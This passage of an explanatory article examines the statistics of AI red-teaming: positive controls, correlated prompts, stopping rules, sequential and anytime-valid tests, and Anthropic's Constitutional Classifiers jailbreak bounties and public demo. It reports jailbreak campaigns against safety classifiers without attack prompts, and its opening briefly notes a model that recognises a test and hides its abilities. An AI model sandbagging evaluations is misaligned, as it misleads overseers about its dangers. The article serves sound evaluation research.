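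A high attack success rate therefore isn't enough to make a red team's failure informative. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Without one, readers can't tell whether the model is safe or the red team was weak. A model that recognises the test and hides its abilities would still make the result look more reassuring than it should.

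Benchmark prompts can overlap too, because writers often produce many from one template. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones and the limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the published figure.

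The 2023 Claude 2 model card reports harmful results per prompt but not per response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts had a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

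### Stopping at the first success

Fiu's challenge offered its prize only to the first person to succeed, and many red teams also stop once they have broken the model. One success shows that the model can fail. But dividing one by the number of attempts overestimates the success rate on average, as it did for the tester who retried each task until an attempt succeeded.

If the true success rate is p and each team reports 1/N, where N is the attempt on which it first succeeded, the average report is the sum, over every n from 1 upwards, of 1/n times the probability that the first success comes on attempt n:

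Σ (1/n) × p(1 − p)^(n − 1) = −p × ln(p) / (1 − p)

For p = 0.01, the average reported rate is about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. The median team succeeds on its 69th attempt and reports 1.4%. But nearly a tenth of teams succeed within ten attempts and report 10% or more, and they account for about three-fifths of the average. If teams give up after 100 attempts and only the successful ones publish, the average published rate is 7%.

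A team can remove the bias by deciding in advance to continue until it has r successes, with r at least 2, and then reporting

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

The last attempt is always a success because the team stops there, so the formula leaves it out of both the success count and the attempt count. If the third success comes on attempt 250, the estimate is 2/249, or 0.80%, instead of 3/250, or 1.2%.

To see that this is right on average, note that the r-th success comes on attempt n with probability

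C(n − 1, r − 1) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r)

Multiplying by (r − 1)/(n − 1) turns C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2). Taking one factor of p outside the sum leaves the probabilities that the (r − 1)-th success comes on attempt n − 1. These add up to 1, so the average estimate is p.

Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. When successes are rare, the standard deviation is about p/√(r − 2), so with three successes it is as large as the rate itself. With ten successes it falls to about a third of the rate, but getting ten would take around 1,000 attempts at a 1% success rate. A team that has already stopped at its first success should report a range, because a first success on attempt 100 is consistent with any rate from 0.025% to 3.7%.

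### Repeated checks and false alarms

Stopping early can also distort comparisons. Suppose a developer tests whether new safeguards resist attacks better than old ones, checks for a statistically significant difference after every batch of attacks, and stops when it finds one. If the old and new safeguards are equally good, a single check at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Repeated checks raise that rate, because each one is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result.

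Medical researchers worked this out decades ago, because they often look at a trial's results while it is still running. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm, along with the stricter level that each check needs to keep the overall chance at 5%:

| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm at the 5% level | Level needed at each check |
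|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | – |
| Unlimited | 100% | – |

Ten separate experiments would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The figure for ten checks on a single experiment is lower because each check reuses the earlier data.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how likely repeated testing is to find an effect that isn't there, including for yes-or-no results like those of a red-team test. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced their figures by simulating a fair coin and testing it for bias after every flip. When testing at the 5% significance level, 26% of the simulations had wrongly found a bias by the 150th flip.

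Pocock's example is a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned checks. At the last one, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant if this had been the only test. With five checks, it had to be below 0.0158, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. His correction works only if the researchers decide the number of checks beforehand. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson also wanted trial protocols to specify the timing of the checks.

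Safety testing has a similar problem. Suppose a developer runs 300 prompts, patches the model if any response is harmful, and repeats the test with new prompts until no response is harmful. If the patches do nothing and the true rate of harmful responses stays at 1%, each round has a 4.9% chance of coming out clean. Within ten rounds, the developer has a 40% chance of getting a clean result to publish. A report of a clean result should therefore state how many rounds came before it.

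### Does the stopping rule matter?

Suppose two red teams each make 100 attempts and succeed three times. One had planned to make 100 attempts, while the other had planned to stop at its third success, which came on the hundredth attempt. Statisticians disagree about whether the two teams have the same evidence.

Frequentist statisticians say no. They judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many uses, and a team's plan determines what other results it could have got. The unbiased estimate is 3% for the first team and 2/99, or 2.0%, for the second. The 95% upper limits are 7.6% and 6.2%.

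Bayesians usually say yes. They update their prior using only the probability of the results that occurred. For both teams this is p^3 × (1 − p)^97 times a constant, and the constant cancels. With a uniform prior, both get an estimate of 3.9%. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) discusses a similar example and quotes the Bayesian statistician L.J. Savage, who thought this idea "patently wrong" when he first heard it in 1952 but later could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it.

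*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) makes the best argument for the Bayesian side. A researcher who stops when the results look good makes good-looking results more likely both when the effect is real and when it isn't. The ratio of those two probabilities stays the same, so the researcher can't fool a reader who relies on it. The paper calls optional stopping cheating when it is used with p-values.

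According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), this immunity holds only under certain conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. *Safe Testing* (2019) gives the example of a prior that depends on the planned number of observations. If the researcher stops early, neither the prior for the planned number nor the prior for the actual number is correct. The immunity also depends on readers seeing all the data, so a developer that leaves out its first nine rounds of testing misleads Bayesians too.

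*Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) raises the objection most relevant to AI companies, which is that stopping rules can matter even to a Bayesian if the decision-maker's policy influences which stopping rule someone with different interests chooses. A regulator that accepted any sufficiently favourable result, whatever the stopping rule, would encourage developers to keep testing until they got one. The Bayesian argument is convincing for a researcher deciding what to believe from a complete set of results, but a regulator setting rules for companies also needs to know how often those rules would let a dangerous model through.

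### Tests that allow stopping at any moment

Some statistical tests keep their error rate no matter how often the tester checks the results. Abraham Wald published the first well-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in clinical trials, partly because it can go on indefinitely without reaching a decision.

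The test works like a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that its model fails on at most 1% of prompts, and an auditor suspects 5%. The auditor starts with $1. Each failure multiplies this money by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each safe response multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

so the bets are fair and the auditor can't expect to make money. If more than one auditor in 20 could reach $20 and stop there, auditors would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An auditor who rejects the developer's claim on reaching $20 will therefore be wrong at most 5% of the time, even when checking after every response. Two failures in the first seven prompts would be enough, as would three in the first 47.

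Statisticians call the auditor's money an e-process, and tests of this kind anytime-valid. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that rejecting the claim only when the total reaches 1/α limits the error rate to α. In this example, the total is also the ratio a Bayesian would use to compare rates of 1% and 5%, so both frequentist and Bayesian methods allow the auditor to stop at any time here.

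Tests based on betting can also be used to show that a model is safe. A tester who wants to reject a failure rate of 1% or more can bet everything on a perfect record. Each safe response multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and the total reaches $20 after 299 safe responses, the same number as in Kaur's table. A single failure loses everything. If the tester bets on a failure rate of 0.1% instead, a clean run needs 332 responses, 33 more than before, but a failure only divides the money by ten. After one failure, the tester can continue and still reach $20 with 586 safe responses in total, so they are less tempted to discard the first batch and start again.

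Red teams also choose what to test next based on what they have just found. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, designed tests that allow this. The developer claims that the model performs acceptably on every sizeable group of inputs. At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the model will fail. If the developer's claim is true, the auditor can't make money on average, however they choose the groups. In the experiments, the audits sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 cases.

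Kaur's rule that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial concerns campaigns that find nothing, so it does not conflict with counting every case here. If the developer's claim is true, failures should be rare in whatever group the auditor picks, so each failure is evidence against the claim. If the auditor finds none, they may just have picked the wrong groups. Zhou and colleagues agree that passing an audit normally shows only that this auditor's strategy did not work. Passing shows more if the auditor would eventually find any failure that exists. They warn against general claims of safety after a weak audit. Their method also requires each group to make up a minimum share of all inputs, so it is better suited to ordinary errors than to one carefully written jailbreak.

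### Bounties measured in hours

Attempts are a poor unit when one attempt might take a second and another a week, so some companies measure red-teaming in hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran to test classifiers that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 actively participated over two months, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

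Anthropic put the total effort at more than 3,000 hours. Its best estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. If discoveries come at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to attempts. After 3,000 hours without a discovery, the 95% upper limit on the rate is one per 1,000 hours.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demo of a protected model, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that four people did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Had it closed after five days, Anthropic would have had a second clean result. On 9 February, the day before the demo closed, The Decoder (2025) quoted Anthropic's Jan Leike as writing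 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

The demo's result is consistent with the bounty's. If the true rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a bounty of 3,000 hours would have a 44% chance of finding nothing. The two also differed in ways that matter. The demo graded answers automatically, so attackers could see at once how close they were, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal use it could have investigated users who kept setting them off.

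The timing suggests that the rate of discovery was not constant. If each of the four successes had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the two-day cutoff was chosen after seeing the results. But there are good reasons to expect a rise, since participants learned as they went and Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day.

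Total hours can therefore mislead, because a thousand people working for an hour each are not equivalent to one person working for a thousand hours. The 183 people in the first bounty averaged about 16 hours each using the 3,000-hour figure, or 26 hours using the best estimate. In later tests of similar classifiers, finding a universal jailbreak took an average of 27 hours against one system and 100 hours against another, so many participants in the first bounty may have stopped too soon. Counting each person as one campaign gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the share of such people who would succeed. In the demo, one person out of 339 succeeded, or 0.3%, which is well below that limit.

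Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four generations of the system. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
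| Single classifier that reads whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The final version has the lowest rate, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it substantially more robust. The red-teaming evidence for this is weak, because the final version received far fewer attempts than the previous generation. If it were no more robust than that generation, red-teamers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. They spent 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper limit of one per 580 hours, looser than the limit from the first bounty.

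Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the fastest discovery against the final version took 30 hours, longer than the fastest against any other system. This comparison favours whichever system has the fewest discoveries, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if all the vulnerabilities are equally hard to find.

Whether a red-team test finds a jailbreak can depend heavily on who does the testing. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage classifier without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found more than one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.
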